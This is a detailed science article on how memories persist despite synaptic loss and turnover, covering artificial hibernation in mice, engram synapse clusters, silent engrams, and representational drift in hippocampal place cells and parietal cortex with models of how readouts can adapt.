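Ordinary synaptic turnover gives the brain weeks to compensate for each loss. A team led by Kazumasa Tanaka at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology studied a much faster loss in *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato et al., 2026). They activated a particular set of neurons to put mice into a hibernation-like state for 48 hours, after which the mice woke. Takeshi Sakurai's group had introduced this technique in 2020.

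Electrodes in the hippocampus showed that neurons fired about 70% less during hibernation. The researchers also took brain tissue from different mice before, during and after hibernation and counted synapses with an electron microscope. Tanaka told Live Science, in *Memory may not work how we thought*, that the loss began within 30 minutes and more than half the synapses were gone within 24 hours. Electron microscopy shows synapses directly, so this count does not rely on spines as a proxy.

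GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that synapses on large and small spines were equally likely to disappear during hibernation. Ordinary turnover mainly affects small spines, so hibernation does more than speed up ordinary turnover. The finding also counts against the idea that a memory survives because large, strong synapses resist loss.

Before hibernation, some mice had learned that they would get a mild shock in one box but not in another, which the researchers tested by measuring how much the mice froze in each. Other mice had learned where to find sugar pellets in a plus-shaped maze. After waking, the mice did as well on both tasks as mice that had not hibernated. According to WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), a news release from Sakurai's institute, recall even improved in some cases. *Putting mice into hibernation causes a major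 loss of synapses* (2026) describes a control experiment in which damage to the hippocampus after training abolished the memories. This rules out the possibility that the memories survived because another brain region had already taken over.

The hippocampal code for place also survived. Place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, fired in the same spots after hibernation as before, and a decoder could locate the mouse just as accurately. The unchanged firing locations are better evidence than the decoding, because a decoder refitted after the mice woke could also have worked with a new code. Lin and colleagues also used calcium imaging to compare place cells over about ten days in mice that had hibernated and mice that had not. The comparison matters because place cells change somewhat in that time even without hibernation.

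The mice took the memory tests after waking, when their spines could already have regrown. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a mouse can remember while half of its hippocampal synapses are missing.

Tanaka argues that if memories are stored in the strength of individual synapses, losing more than half of them should impair memory. But a memory spread over many synapses can withstand a large random loss. As an invented example, suppose a CA1 neuron has 100 synapses that are active in the box where the mouse got a shock, and another 60 that are active in the neutral box. If each synapse has a 50% chance of surviving, the neuron will keep about 50 of the first group and 30 of the second, give or take four or five. In more than 99% of cases, the shock box will still activate more synapses than the neutral one. A general increase in the neuron's excitability could then restore its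 original firing rate.

### Regrowth, clusters and shared boutons

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why memory might have survived. The first is that many spines reappeared at their old locations after the mice woke, more often than chance would predict. If the new spines rejoined the same axons, this is the kind of repair that the maintained-function view requires. But their location alone doesn't show whether they did, because CA1 is so crowded that a spine in its old position has several axons within reach.

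The second is that some arrangements of synapses seemed to survive hibernation better than others. The researchers used a fluorescent marker to label engram synapses, which connect CA3 and CA1 neurons that both belong to the memory's engram. They then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope.

Two arrangements stood out:

- Clustered engram synapses sit close together on one dendrite but receive input from different axons.
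- A multi-synaptic bouton is a single swelling on an axon that contacts several spines, often on different neurons.

The total number of engram synapses fell during hibernation, but clusters and synapses at multi-synaptic boutons were more likely to remain. Each mouse provided electron microscope images from only one time point, so this conclusion comes from comparing groups of mice rather than following individual clusters through hibernation.

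Either arrangement could plausibly help preserve a memory. Neighboring synapses can reinforce each other's effect on the dendrite, so a cluster might drive the cell more strongly than the same number of scattered synapses. A multi-synaptic bouton that loses one partner but keeps another stays in place, and a spine that regrows nearby could reconnect with it. If so, the surviving synapses would help the lost ones to be rebuilt.

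A comparison with anesthetized mice supports the importance of clusters. The researchers kept another group under long anesthesia and gave them cytochalasin D, a drug that disrupts the internal filaments that shape spines. Both groups lost many synapses, but only the hibernating mice kept their memories. Their clusters also survived. Tanaka told Live Science that the clusters in the anesthetized mice were completely disrupted.

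But the two groups differed in more than their clusters. Cytochalasin D acts on filaments throughout the treated tissue, and it could have impaired memory by preventing regrowth or weakening the remaining synapses. Yu-Ju Lin, the first author, told GEN that her team had found a correlation between clusters and memory but had "not yet proven a causal link". The team hopes to test for a causal link by altering the clusters. If clusters carry the memory, destroying the synapses in them should impair it far more than destroying the same number of scattered engram synapses.

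Even if clusters prove essential, the experiment covers only two days of hibernation and the days that followed. During weeks of ordinary life, CA1 spines turn over, and a cluster could keep its arrangement while its spines are replaced one by one. A cluster would then consist of the same spines for a few days, but only its arrangement would last a month.

### Whether engram cells favor one another

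In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) labeled neurons that were active while mice learned an association, then used electron microscopy to reconstruct the connections from CA3 to CA1 in three dimensions. These engram cells showed no strong preference for connecting to each other, which complicates the idea that memories rest on special connections between them. Instead, the CA3 engram cells had expanded their connections by forming more multi-synaptic boutons, which contacted CA1 neurons whether or not those neurons had been active during learning.

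Both studies found that multi-synaptic boutons matter, and their other findings could both be true. Uytiepo and colleagues asked whether engram cells connect to each other more often than to other cells, while Lin and colleagues asked which connections between engram cells survive hibernation. Engram cells could connect to each other at an ordinary rate and still have those connections clustered. A bias toward connecting to each other could also be strong just after learning and fade before researchers examine the tissue.

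The findings are harder to reconcile on what multi-synaptic boutons store. If a bouton contacts CA1 neurons regardless of whether they belong to the engram, preserving the bouton also preserves many connections outside the engram. The surviving boutons might then preserve information about which CA3 neurons took part in the experience, because those neurons came to contact more cells, but not about which CA1 neurons did. Information about the CA1 neurons would have to be stored another way, perhaps in the clusters or the relative strengths of the synapses.

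### Cooling and natural hibernation

Earlier experiments also found that hibernation-like states remove synapses, but the effects on memory varied. Alzforum's *Cold-Shock Protein Reinvigorates Synapses* describes mice that lost about a quarter of their hippocampal synapses during 45 minutes of cooling and regained them when rewarmed.

In 2022, *Perineuronal nets affect memory and learning after synapse withdrawal* tested whether a place memory could survive such a loss. Perineuronal nets are meshes of protein and sugar around certain neurons, with holes where synapses sit. Because the nets are relatively stable, some researchers had proposed that the pattern of holes stores long-term memories and could guide synapses back into position. In this experiment, the hibernation-like state impaired the mice's memory, though they still did better than untrained mice. Removing the nets beforehand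 did not make the impairment worse, which is evidence against the proposal.

This partial memory loss contrasts with the intact memory that Lin and colleagues found. The studies induced hibernation and tested memory differently, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Still, the contrast suggests that how synapses disappear and recover may be as important as how many disappear.

Mice also naturally enter torpor, a shorter state of low metabolism. In *Torpor enhances synaptic strength and restores memory performance*, a single bout increased long-term potentiation in the hippocampus and improved memory of a place where the mice had received a shock, without causing any loss of synapses. If waking from artificial hibernation has a similar effect, it could help compensate for lost synapses and might explain why recall sometimes improved in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

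*Memory on ice* reports that Columbian ground squirrels remembered a maze after nine months of natural hibernation. On their first trial afterwards, experienced squirrels outperformed squirrels new to the maze by 41–98%, depending on the measure. This makes it less likely that retention is peculiar to artificially hibernating mice, but the evidence is behavioral and doesn't show which synapses kept the memory.

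### Memories that natural cues cannot reach

A memory can also persist when the animal cannot recall it on its own. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, labeled neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a box, and made these "engram cells" sensitive to light. Shortly after training, they gave some of the mice a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The engram cells gained spines and stronger synapses in untreated mice, but not in the drugged mice, which no longer froze when they returned to the box. The drugged mice did freeze when the researchers activated their engram cells with light.

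Neuroscientists call such a memory a silent engram, because artificial stimulation can revive it but natural cues cannot. Strong inputs to the engram cells seem necessary for the sight and smell of the box to activate them. Light bypasses the weakened inputs by making the cells fire directly, and once the cells are active, their existing connections are enough to produce the fearful response.

Ryan and colleagues also found that engram cells in the dentate gyrus, which sends input to CA3, remained preferentially connected to engram cells in CA3 despite the drug. This differs from what Uytiepo and colleagues saw between CA3 and CA1. The two pathways may store memories differently, but the methods also differ. Ryan and colleagues tested whether activating one group of cells produced a response in the other, whereas Uytiepo and colleagues mapped physical contacts, which may not all be equally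 effective.

Later experiments from the same laboratory showed that light could still revive silent engrams eight days after training. Increasing the number of spines on the silent engram cells made the mice freeze in the box again without light. Spine growth therefore affects whether a mouse can use a memory, even if the memory can last without it. On the fixed-parts view, the memory could still be stored in the pattern of connections between engram cells, but that pattern would have to survive the turnover of the spines that form it.

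## Place cells in the hippocampus

CA1 neurons replace many of their spines within a few weeks, so one might expect their activity to change as well. Most research on this question concerns place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. Different cells have fields in different spots, so a mouse's place cells fire one after another as it runs down a track, and an observer can tell where the mouse is from which cells are active. On a narrow track, many cells fire only when the mouse runs in one direction.

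For 30 or 40 years, neuroscientists thought that specific neurons encoded the memory of a place, as Daniel Dombeck of Northwestern University explains in Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain*. Electrode recordings seemed to support this because they showed cells with stable fields, but they usually covered a few dozen cells or fewer, for a week at most.

### Ten sessions on the same track

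In 2013, Yaniv Ziv's team at Stanford followed far more cells for much longer. In *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, Lee and Brandon (2023) call this work a landmark. The team imaged CA1 in ten sessions over 45 days as mice ran back and forth on a familiar 84-centimeter track, each carrying a microscope that weighed less than 2 grams. They tracked between 515 and 1,040 cells in each of four mice.

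About 31% of the tracked cells were active in any one session, but the active cells changed from session to session. Most cells (57%) were active in only one or two sessions, and 2.8% were active on the track in all ten. If every cell had an independent 31% chance of being active in each session, about 34% of the cells active at least once would be active in only one or two sessions, and about one cell in 120,000 would be active in all ten. So a cell that was active in one session was more likely than other cells to be active in another.

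About 20% of the cells active in a session carried enough information about the mouse's position to count as place cells. About a quarter of these had a place field again in a session five days later, and about 15% had one 30 days later. This overlap is small but larger than the 6% or so expected by chance, since about 31% of all the tracked cells were active on a given day and 20% of those had a place field.

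When a cell regained a field, the field was nearly always in the same spot. The median shift was 3.5 centimeters, compared with a median field width of 24 centimeters, and fields had moved no farther after 30 days than after five.

Ziv's team then fitted decoders to one day's activity and used them to locate the mouse on other days. When they fitted and tested a decoder on the same day, its median error was nearly always below 7 centimeters. Errors grew only modestly with the time between fitting and testing, with medians of about 7–13 centimeters after 30 days.

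These decoders used only cells that had place fields on both days, which the researchers could select because they already had both recordings. A downstream neuron receives spikes from all the active cells that connect to it, including those that have gained fields since the first day. The cells with fields on both days carry enough information to locate the mouse, but the experiment doesn't establish that the brain could extract it with a fixed readout.

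### Which cells fire and where they fire

In the invented example of five cells in a corridor, cell B's firing rate at one spot fell from 8 spikes per second to zero. Cell B might have stopped firing in the corridor, or its place field might have moved to another spot. If cells only become silent or active from day to day, a spike from a given cell always indicates the same place, so a readout set up on day 1 gets a weaker but still correct signal. If fields move, the same spike comes to indicate a different place, and an unchanged readout will make mistakes.

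Ziv's team saw mostly the first kind. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* reported the same pattern in mice that ran on two familiar tracks every other day for two weeks. The researchers made the tracks as distinct as they could, with different shapes, floors, odors and reward flavors. The set of active cells changed from session to session on both tracks, but the fields stayed in place.

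Calcium imaging could exaggerate this kind of change. The indicator that Ziv's team used responds well to bursts of spikes but barely to single ones, so a cell that stopped firing in bursts would seem to fall silent. Electrode recordings don't have this problem, but they too show that firing rates change. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment by Mankin's team, who recorded the same cells in one box eight times over two and a quarter days. The firing rates of CA1 place cells grew steadily less similar to those in the first session, though the example cells kept their fields in the same locations. Rates changed less in CA3 and more in the neighboring area CA2.

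Other researchers have found that fields do move. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* breaks drift down into the formation, disappearance and relocation of individual fields. Part of the disagreement may come from which cells researchers count as place cells. In that study, more than 90% of active cells in two mazes qualified, compared with about 20% on Ziv's track. According to *The Precision of Place Fields Governs Their Fate across Epochs of Experience*, spatially imprecise fields tend to move, while precise ones tend to stay put or vanish. A strict definition of a place cell probably favors precise fields, which would make the surviving fields look more stable.

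### Drift or uncontrolled behavior

Mistakes in matching cells are unlikely to explain these results. Ziv's team estimated that they aligned sessions to within 1 micrometer, and even the closest cells were at least 6 micrometers apart. The stable field locations are further evidence, because confusing one cell with another would usually have paired fields in unrelated places. But this check works only for cells that regained a field, so it can't rule out that some of the cells that seemed to fall silent had slipped out of focus.

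A more serious objection is that slow changes in behavior or surroundings can look like drift. Over the weeks, a mouse might start running faster or straighter, or the smell or sound of the track might change.

Recordings from bats are the best evidence for this objection. In 2022, William Liberti's team used wireless calcium imaging to follow CA1 neurons in bats that repeatedly flew nearly the same routes through a familiar room. Most neurons kept their activity and spatial tuning for days and weeks, and the apparent changes came largely from differences in how the bats flew. When the team switched off the lights, the bats flew differently and the neural code seemed unstable, but this instability largely disappeared when the researchers compared only similar flights. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* cites these recordings, along with an analysis of the mouse visual system,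 as evidence that behavioral variability can account for drift.

Dombeck's laboratory tested the objection by holding the surroundings constant. In *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), Jason Climer and his colleagues had mice run on a treadmill through the same virtual maze in every session. A cone over the nose delivered the same smell each time, and white noise masked other sounds. The researchers also compared runs at the same speed. Dombeck told Live Science he had been sure these controls would reduce drift.

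IFLScience reports that of 391 place cells identified in six mice on the first day, only 164 (41.9%) had the same fields on day 5. Around 5–10% of the recorded cells fired consistently in every session. The second figure is lower partly because the test is stricter. A cell that lost its field on day 3 and regained it by day 5 would count toward the 41.9% but not the 5–10%.

Ziv's team found a 25% overlap after five days, but the two teams used different indicators, microscopes and definitions of a place field, so the higher figure of 41.9% does not show that the controls made the code more stable. The comparison within Climer's experiment is a better test. Differences in the sensory environment or in behavior did not detectably change the rate of drift there, although reducing them should have slowed drift if they were its main cause. With six mice, the experiment could have missed a small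 effect, and a treadmill cannot hold thirst or attention constant. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* also found drift over six days in an unchanging virtual corridor, even though the shares of active, silent and place cells stayed constant.

The bat and mouse results can both be correct. Bats may have a more stable hippocampal code than mice, or flying a fixed route may stabilize the code in a way that running through a virtual maze does not. Nobody has yet separated these possibilities by recording both species on comparable tasks. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025), a review of many species and brain regions, concludes that drift is widespread but not universal. The bat results show that a CA1 code can stay stable for weeks. If bat spines turn over as mouse spines do, synaptic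 turnover doesn't make drift inevitable.

In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) markedly reduced drift in CA1 by inhibiting granule cells, the main neurons of the dentate gyrus, which is upstream of CA1. They did this while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments. The reduction is harder to explain as an artifact, because errors in matching cells should not depend on whether the dentate gyrus is active, and the researchers had not changed what the mice saw. The result also suggests that drift in CA1 is not caused only by random molecular changes within CA1.

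Opinion has also shifted toward accepting drift as real. When several teams first reported it, many colleagues dismissed it as experimental error. According to The Transmitter, five attendees at the start of the four-day Janelia meeting on drift voted that it was largely a measurement artifact or the result of weak statistics, and by the end nobody definitely held that view. But people who attend a meeting on drift are not a random sample of neuroscientists, and some objections remained. David Leopold of the National Institute of Mental Health questioned whether we should expect neurons to respond in a fixed way, since the brain's job is to adapt.

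Head direction cells, which are also part of the brain's navigation system, fire when an animal faces a particular direction. The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* reports that they keep their preferred direction for weeks. They may therefore give the more changeable parts of the system a stable reference.

### The cells that stay stable

Climer's team found that excitability, meaning how readily a cell fires, was the best predictor of a place cell's stability. More excitable cells drifted less over the following days. In Touchstone (2025), a news release from the University of Illinois, Dombeck says that one cannot point to a single group of neurons as the store of a given spatial memory. Climer, in the same release, calls the small core of stable neurons "special". The fixed-parts view would predict such a core.

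There are two reasons for caution. First, Ziv's team found no correlation between a cell's activity and the number of sessions it took part in. Their less sensitive indicator may have missed one, and activity is only an indirect measure of excitability, but the result is still hard to reconcile with Climer's. Second, Climer's core was stable over five days, whereas a mouse can remember a place for weeks. Excitability changes, so the core may contain different cells a month later.

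It is also unclear how much the mice needed their place cells for these tasks. A mouse can run back and forth on a straight track without remembering much about it, so unchanged running is weak evidence that its memory of the track is intact. Lee and Brandon describe the effect of drift on cognition as unexplored.

### Elapsed time and experience

Drift could result from the passage of time, from repeated visits to a place, or from both. These are hard to separate when a mouse visits the same track at regular intervals, because time and visits increase together. In *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023) separated them by using two familiar environments. The mice visited the environments at different intervals, every two days or every four, according to an earlier conference abstract, *Differential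 effects of time and experience on hippocampal representational drift* (Geva, 2022).

After eight days, such a mouse has returned to one environment four times and to the other twice. If drift depends only on time, the codes for the two environments will have changed equally. If it depends only on the number of visits, the code for the first will have changed about twice as much.

Firing rates changed mainly with time, and these changes were shared across both environments, whereas spatial tuning changed mainly with experience, and a change in one environment did not carry over to the other. The two kinds of change were largely independent, so a cell whose firing rate had changed was not especially likely to have shifted its place field.

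Khatib's team reached a compatible result over much shorter periods. According to Lee and Brandon, the more a mouse actively explored a familiar environment within a single day, the more its CA1 code changed, regardless of how much time had passed. Lee and Brandon suggest that passive processes such as molecular turnover might cause the changes that come with time, while synaptic plasticity during exploration causes those that come with experience. If so, the random synaptic changes described in earlier sections would account for only part of the drift in CA1.

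The behavioral objection also applies to these experiments. Both teams checked that several measured aspects of behavior did not explain their results. But a mouse that explores for longer also behaves in more varied ways, so, as Lee and Brandon point out, the effects of experience and behavioral variability are hard to distinguish. Climer's results make variability a less likely explanation, though his team did not vary the amount of experience in the same way.

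If experience drives drift, it might do so because the brain uses the same neurons for many memories, and storing new ones disturbs the old ones. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv tested this in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift* by giving mice new experiences away from a familiar environment. The code for the familiar environment drifted less than it did without those experiences, whereas it should have drifted more if new memories were disturbing it.

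GoodSmith and colleagues found that drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes and did not build up continuously during an experience. A mouse that explores more often also goes through more transitions, so some apparent effects of experience might come from the transitions themselves. Transitions could not easily explain an effect of the amount of exploration within one uninterrupted visit.

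Dombeck and Ziv's team both suggest that drift may be useful. If each visit to a place activates a partly different set of cells, the brain could store separate memories of nearly identical visits. The finding that drift clusters at transitions fits this idea, but it doesn't show that the brain uses drift this way. A test would be to reduce drift in mice and see whether they become worse at telling similar visits apart.

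### Telling places apart after the code has changed

Even if individual cells change, the relations between the codes for different places might last. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (Keinath, Mosser and Brandon, 2022) tested this in five mice over 32 days. The mice first became familiar with two boxes of different shapes. They then explored those boxes and four with intermediate shapes, with one 20-minute recording a day. The researchers tracked 4,070 CA1 cells in total.

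For each session they mapped how strongly every cell fired at each position, then measured how similar the maps were between every pair of sessions. They plotted the sessions as points on a plane, with similar sessions close together. In every mouse, the points spread out in one direction as the days passed and in another according to the shape of the box. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, at angles of 85 to 100 degrees. The direction of drift differed by only 4 to 24 degrees between the two familiar boxes.

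An invented example with two cells shows why the right angle matters. Suppose cell F fires at 9 spikes per second in a square box and 3 in a round one, while cell G fires at 2 and 8. A downstream neuron that subtracts G's rate from F's gets +7 in the square box and −5 in the round one. If drift adds 4 spikes per second to both cells in both boxes, all four rates change but the differences stay the same, so the same readout still distinguishes the boxes. This drift lies in the null space of the readout. If drift instead raised F's rate and lowered G's by the same amount, the readout would eventually fail to distinguish them.

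Keinath and colleagues then tested whether they could identify a box from recordings made weeks earlier. They compared the activity in one session with the activity in six sessions from another part of the experiment, one for each box shape, and guessed the shape with the most similar activity. The guesses were about as accurate after 19 days or more as after shorter gaps, even though the best match was significantly less similar. Accuracy stayed high whether they used only cells active in both sessions or counted missing cells as silent.

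This result is better evidence for a lasting function than the decoding of position on Ziv's track, because it held even when the researchers did not restrict the comparison to cells that were active both times. But the information about shape might have survived partly because the cells that carried it changed less than the others. Cells whose activity clearly reflected the shape of the box tended to be more stable, and many showed little sign of drift. It is also uncertain how far the result extends, because the boxes were all similar to one another, as McGill University points out in its account of the work.

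Decoding an animal's position within a box is a more demanding test of stability than decoding which box it is in, and recent results are mixed. *Representational drift in hippocampal CA1 is geometrically preserved*, a conference poster by Sylte (2026), reports that the relations between activity patterns survive drift. But in another poster, *Drift and stability in memory-related activity of hippocampal neurons*, decoders that located a mouse accurately within a session failed on other days. The mice in that experiment had to alternate between locations. The share of their neurons with place tuning varied from 30% to 75% across days, whereas it stayed roughly constant on Ziv's track. A fixed decoder can fail even when the relations between activity patterns survive, if the whole pattern shifts relative to the individual cells. In that case a downstream area would have to adjust its readout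 as the cells changed.

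## Parietal cortex and how a changing code can be read

Much of what researchers know about how far a downstream area would have to adjust to drift comes from recordings of the posterior parietal cortex, which helps mice turn what they see into a choice of movement. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons there for weeks while mice performed a task they had already mastered. Later studies used the same recordings to calculate how much of the drift would disturb a fixed readout and to model how the brain could correct for it.

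### Weeks in the same virtual maze

Five mice ran on a ball in front of a screen that showed a T-shaped corridor. Along the first half of the 4.5-meter route, the walls were either black with white dots or white with black dots. The mouse earned a drop of sweetened milk by turning right at the end if the walls had been black, or left if they had been white. Along the second half, the walls looked the same on every trial, so the mouse had to remember the earlier pattern. Rule and colleagues report in their 2019 review that the mice chose correctly on more than 90% of trials for weeks.

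Mice need the parietal cortex for this task, whereas they may not need their place cells to run back and forth on a track. When the researchers silenced the area with light in a separate group of mice, correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had learned the task. Silencing it only during the first half of the route also impaired performance, but doing so only during the second half had no significant effect. The light may also have disturbed neighboring areas.

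The researchers imaged 100–300 neurons a day in each mouse for three to eight weeks. On any one day, each active neuron tended to fire at a particular location along the route, and together the neurons covered all of it. Over the following weeks, some neurons stopped firing at their preferred location or switched to another, while others gained one. The share of neurons with a preferred location stayed constant. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the recordings in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* and found that 60% of neurons with strong location tuning changed their preferred location within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days.

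Neurons also gained and lost information about which way the mouse should turn. On a given day, about 29% of active neurons distinguished black-wall trials from white-wall trials, but only about 2% of these did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Only 4.7% of neurons switched from firing more on one kind of trial to firing more on the other, compared with the 45–50% expected if neurons had exchanged roles at random.

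A decoder fitted to one day's activity became steadily worse at telling the two kinds of trial apart as the interval grew, but it stayed above chance over the intervals tested, up to 20 days. The rarity of reversals explains this pattern because, as with place cells, a neuron that drops out only weakens a fixed readout, while one that changes what it signals pushes the readout toward the wrong answer. Decoders refitted each day performed about equally well throughout, so the neurons' activity still carried the information in a different form.

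Driscoll and colleagues checked whether changes in behavior could explain the drift. They modeled each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, its position, the kind of trial and the rewards. A model fitted on one day predicted activity well on neighboring days, but over long intervals it did no better than a baseline model without those variables. The mice also performed almost perfectly on the first few trials of each day, so they were not relearning the task each day. But the model had no measure of where the mice were looking. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* argues that changes in how an animal samples a scene account for part of the observed drift.

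The researchers could identify a neuron only on days when it was active, so they may have underestimated how often neurons joined or left the code.

Two of the mice later learned which way to turn for two new wall patterns. Neurons that responded to the new patterns were more likely than randomly chosen neurons to have responded to the old ones within the previous ten days. While the mice were learning, activity changed slightly more within sessions, but day-to-day drift did not measurably speed up. The area therefore encoded the new associations using many of the same neurons, without greatly disturbing the code for the old associations.

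### What the stable neurons encoded

About 7% of neurons kept a consistent relation to the task and the mouse's behavior for 10–20 days. If fixed parts of the brain keep behavior stable, these neurons are the obvious candidates for storing the lasting association between wall color and turn direction.

Driscoll and colleagues compared decoders using the 20 most consistent neurons in each mouse with decoders using the 20 least consistent. For most of the route, the least consistent neurons gave more accurate information about the trial type, even when the decoder had been fitted up to about a week earlier. The consistent neurons were highly informative only near the end, when the mouse was already turning. Yet the mice needed their parietal cortex during the first half of the route, where the consistent neurons were least informative.

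This is evidence against a stable core of neurons that holds the association, at least in this area. The evidence is indirect because the light silenced stable and changeable neurons together. The recordings also covered only a small part of the area, and the association could depend on stable neurons elsewhere in the brain.

Rule and colleagues also looked for a stable core by ranking neurons each day by how much they helped a decoder. At most 1% of neurons in any mouse stayed in the top 10% throughout. Even neurons with a stable preferred location changed rank, because their reliability varied from day to day. According to *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, differences in stability between neurons are related to how a neuron's activity is coupled to other neurons and to behavior.

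### Changes that leave a readout the same

Suppose a downstream neuron multiplies the firing rate of each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. If **r** is the list of firing rates and **w** the list of weights, its output is

y = **w**·**r** = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

When drift changes the rates by Δ**r**, the output changes by **w**·Δ**r**. If **w**·Δ**r** = 0, the drift lies in the readout's null space and does not affect the output.

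Suppose two neurons with weights (1, 1) fire at rates (3, 1) on the first day, so y = 3 + 1 = 4. Weeks later they fire at (1, 3), and y = 1 + 3 = 4. The change in rates is (−2, 2), and its weighted sum is −2 + 2 = 0. A researcher who recorded only the first neuron would see its rate fall by two thirds and might conclude that the code was breaking down. Imaging a few hundred neurons out of a much larger population carries the same risk.

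The same drift can harm another readout. Suppose a second downstream neuron has weights (1, −1), so its output is the difference between the two rates. The drift changes this output from 3 − 1 = 2 to 1 − 3 = −2. Both outputs stay the same only if the changes in the two rates add up to zero and are equal, which means neither rate can change.

Each additional independent quantity that the brain reads from the population removes one direction in which the code can change freely. With N neurons and k such quantities, N − k directions remain. If 100 neurons encode a mouse's position, speed and heading, 97 directions are still free. If drift is equally likely in every direction, an average of only 3% of its squared size would fall along the other three. Driscoll and colleagues similarly argue that most drift can be harmless without any mechanism that steers it.

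The same population can encode some quantities more stably than others. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* fitted decoders to activity in this neighboring area on the first day of five-day experiments. Decoders for the mouse's surroundings and the outcome of a trial stayed accurate longer than decoders for its choice of movement.

Even a small amount of drift outside the null space adds up if nothing corrects it. Suppose random drift typically changes an output of 4 by 0.1 a day, up or down. Independent random changes partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of time, reaching 0.5 after 25 days and 1, a quarter of the original output, after 100 days. Redundancy alone only delays this loss. But if some process removes just 10% of the accumulated error each day, the typical error levels off at about 0.23, so even a weak correction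 can preserve the output indefinitely.

*Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) distinguishes two accounts of how behavior stays stable. In the null-space account, drift occurs only in directions that do not affect the task. In the covarying account, downstream neurons adjust their connections as the code changes. Researchers can use the parietal recordings to estimate how much these connections would need to change.

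### How much drift escapes the null space

Rule and colleagues used the recordings from four of the five mice to decode position, speed and heading, which are harder to recover than a choice between left and right. Decoders fitted and tested on the same day located the mouse with an average error of 47 centimeters, compared with about 1.5 meters for guessing. They did worse when tested on other days, and the errors grew with the time between fitting and testing.

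That failure alone does not show that the drift left the null space, because many sets of weights work almost equally well on any one day, and the fitting procedure may pick one that later fails when another would have lasted. The researchers therefore looked for a single set that worked across all 7–10 sessions, spread over 7–15 days. The resulting decoders were fairly accurate, though significantly less so than decoders fitted separately to each day.

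The researchers also simulated codes that drifted at random, fast enough to make single-day decoders fail at the observed rate. A single decoder for all days performed much worse on these simulated codes than on the real ones, so the real drift was more orderly than a random walk. In three of the four mice, the simulation matched the data when drift was confined to 14–26 directions, around 20% of those available.

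The drift did not avoid the directions that mattered for behavior. The researchers measured how closely it lined up with the directions in which activity changes as the mouse moves through the maze. A score of 0 is the alignment expected by chance and 1 is perfect alignment with the most important direction, but scores in between are not percentages of the drift. The average score was 0.15, and random drift would exceed about 0.07 only 5% of the time. Drift confined to the null space of these directions would have scored below zero. The drift lined up better (0.36) with the directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial.

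This is the strongest evidence here against a pure null-space account. Some of the drift is harmless, and a fixed readout could work tolerably for a week or two, but Rule and colleagues conclude that drift would eventually make it fail. They could not rule out that unrecorded neurons with stable tuning carry the same information.

The researchers then calculated how much a readout's weights would have to change to keep up with the changing code. Most of these calculations use recorded firing rates, but the downstream neuron is a model because nobody recorded the neurons that receive this activity.

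| Calculation | Change in weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One decoder for all days | None | Somewhat worse than daily decoders |
| A decoder for each day, with changes between days kept small | About 12–25% per session | Close to daily decoders |
| Continuous learning from errors, 100–200 neurons | About 10% per day | Close to the one decoder for all days |
| Continuous learning from errors, 1,238 neurons pooled across mice | Under 4% per day | Set to a target error |
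| Continuous learning from errors, simulated random drift | 93% per day | Set to match the real data |

The model learned continuously by comparing its estimate of the mouse's position with the true position at each moment and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment depends only on the synapse's own input and the shared error signal. The required change per synapse falls as the number of inputs grows, and a real cortical neuron receives at least ten times as many inputs as the model with 100–200 neurons.

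Changes of 4–10% a day are small compared with the 20–30% by which spines in hippocampal slices typically grow or shrink in a day, so synapses can evidently change fast enough. But these spontaneous changes are random, and the readout requires changes in particular directions. Random changes at the readout's own synapses would add to the error it must correct.

The learning rule also depends on knowing the mouse's true position. The view of the maze and the reward after each correct turn could supply part of that information. In their 2019 review, Rule and colleagues propose that prediction errors could be another source. If one brain area learns to predict the activity it receives from another, drift in the sending area will produce a mismatch, which could guide changes in the receiving area. They present this as a hypothesis and call for experiments to test whether such signals exist.

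### Self-healing codes

A readout might also correct itself without any outside information about where the animal is. Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, showed how this could work by simulating 100 input neurons, each of which fired most at one place on a circular track and gradually changed its preferred place. They trained a downstream neuron to fire at one place, then tested whether it could still do so after all its inputs had changed.

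The correction has four steps:

1. **Some inputs drift away.** Many inputs fire at the chosen place, so losing a few weakens the downstream neuron's response there without moving it somewhere else. This is the redundancy that the mechanism needs.
2. **The weaker response creates an error signal.** The neuron has a target for how much its firing should vary from place to place. Its firing now varies less than that, and the shortfall turns on learning.
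3. **The neuron's own firing guides the learning.** Inputs that are active when the neuron fires grow stronger. These include inputs that have only recently begun to fire at the chosen place. Other weights decay.
4. **The response returns to its target and learning stops.** The neuron again responds strongly at the original place, but through a partly different set of inputs.

Leaving out a small constant decay, the change in the weight of input i is

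Δwᵢ ∝ ε(⟨xᵢy⟩ − wᵢ),

where xᵢ is the firing rate of the input, y is the firing rate of the downstream neuron, and the angle brackets mean an average over all places. The error signal ε is the gap between the target variability and the actual variability. The animal's true position does not appear in the equation.

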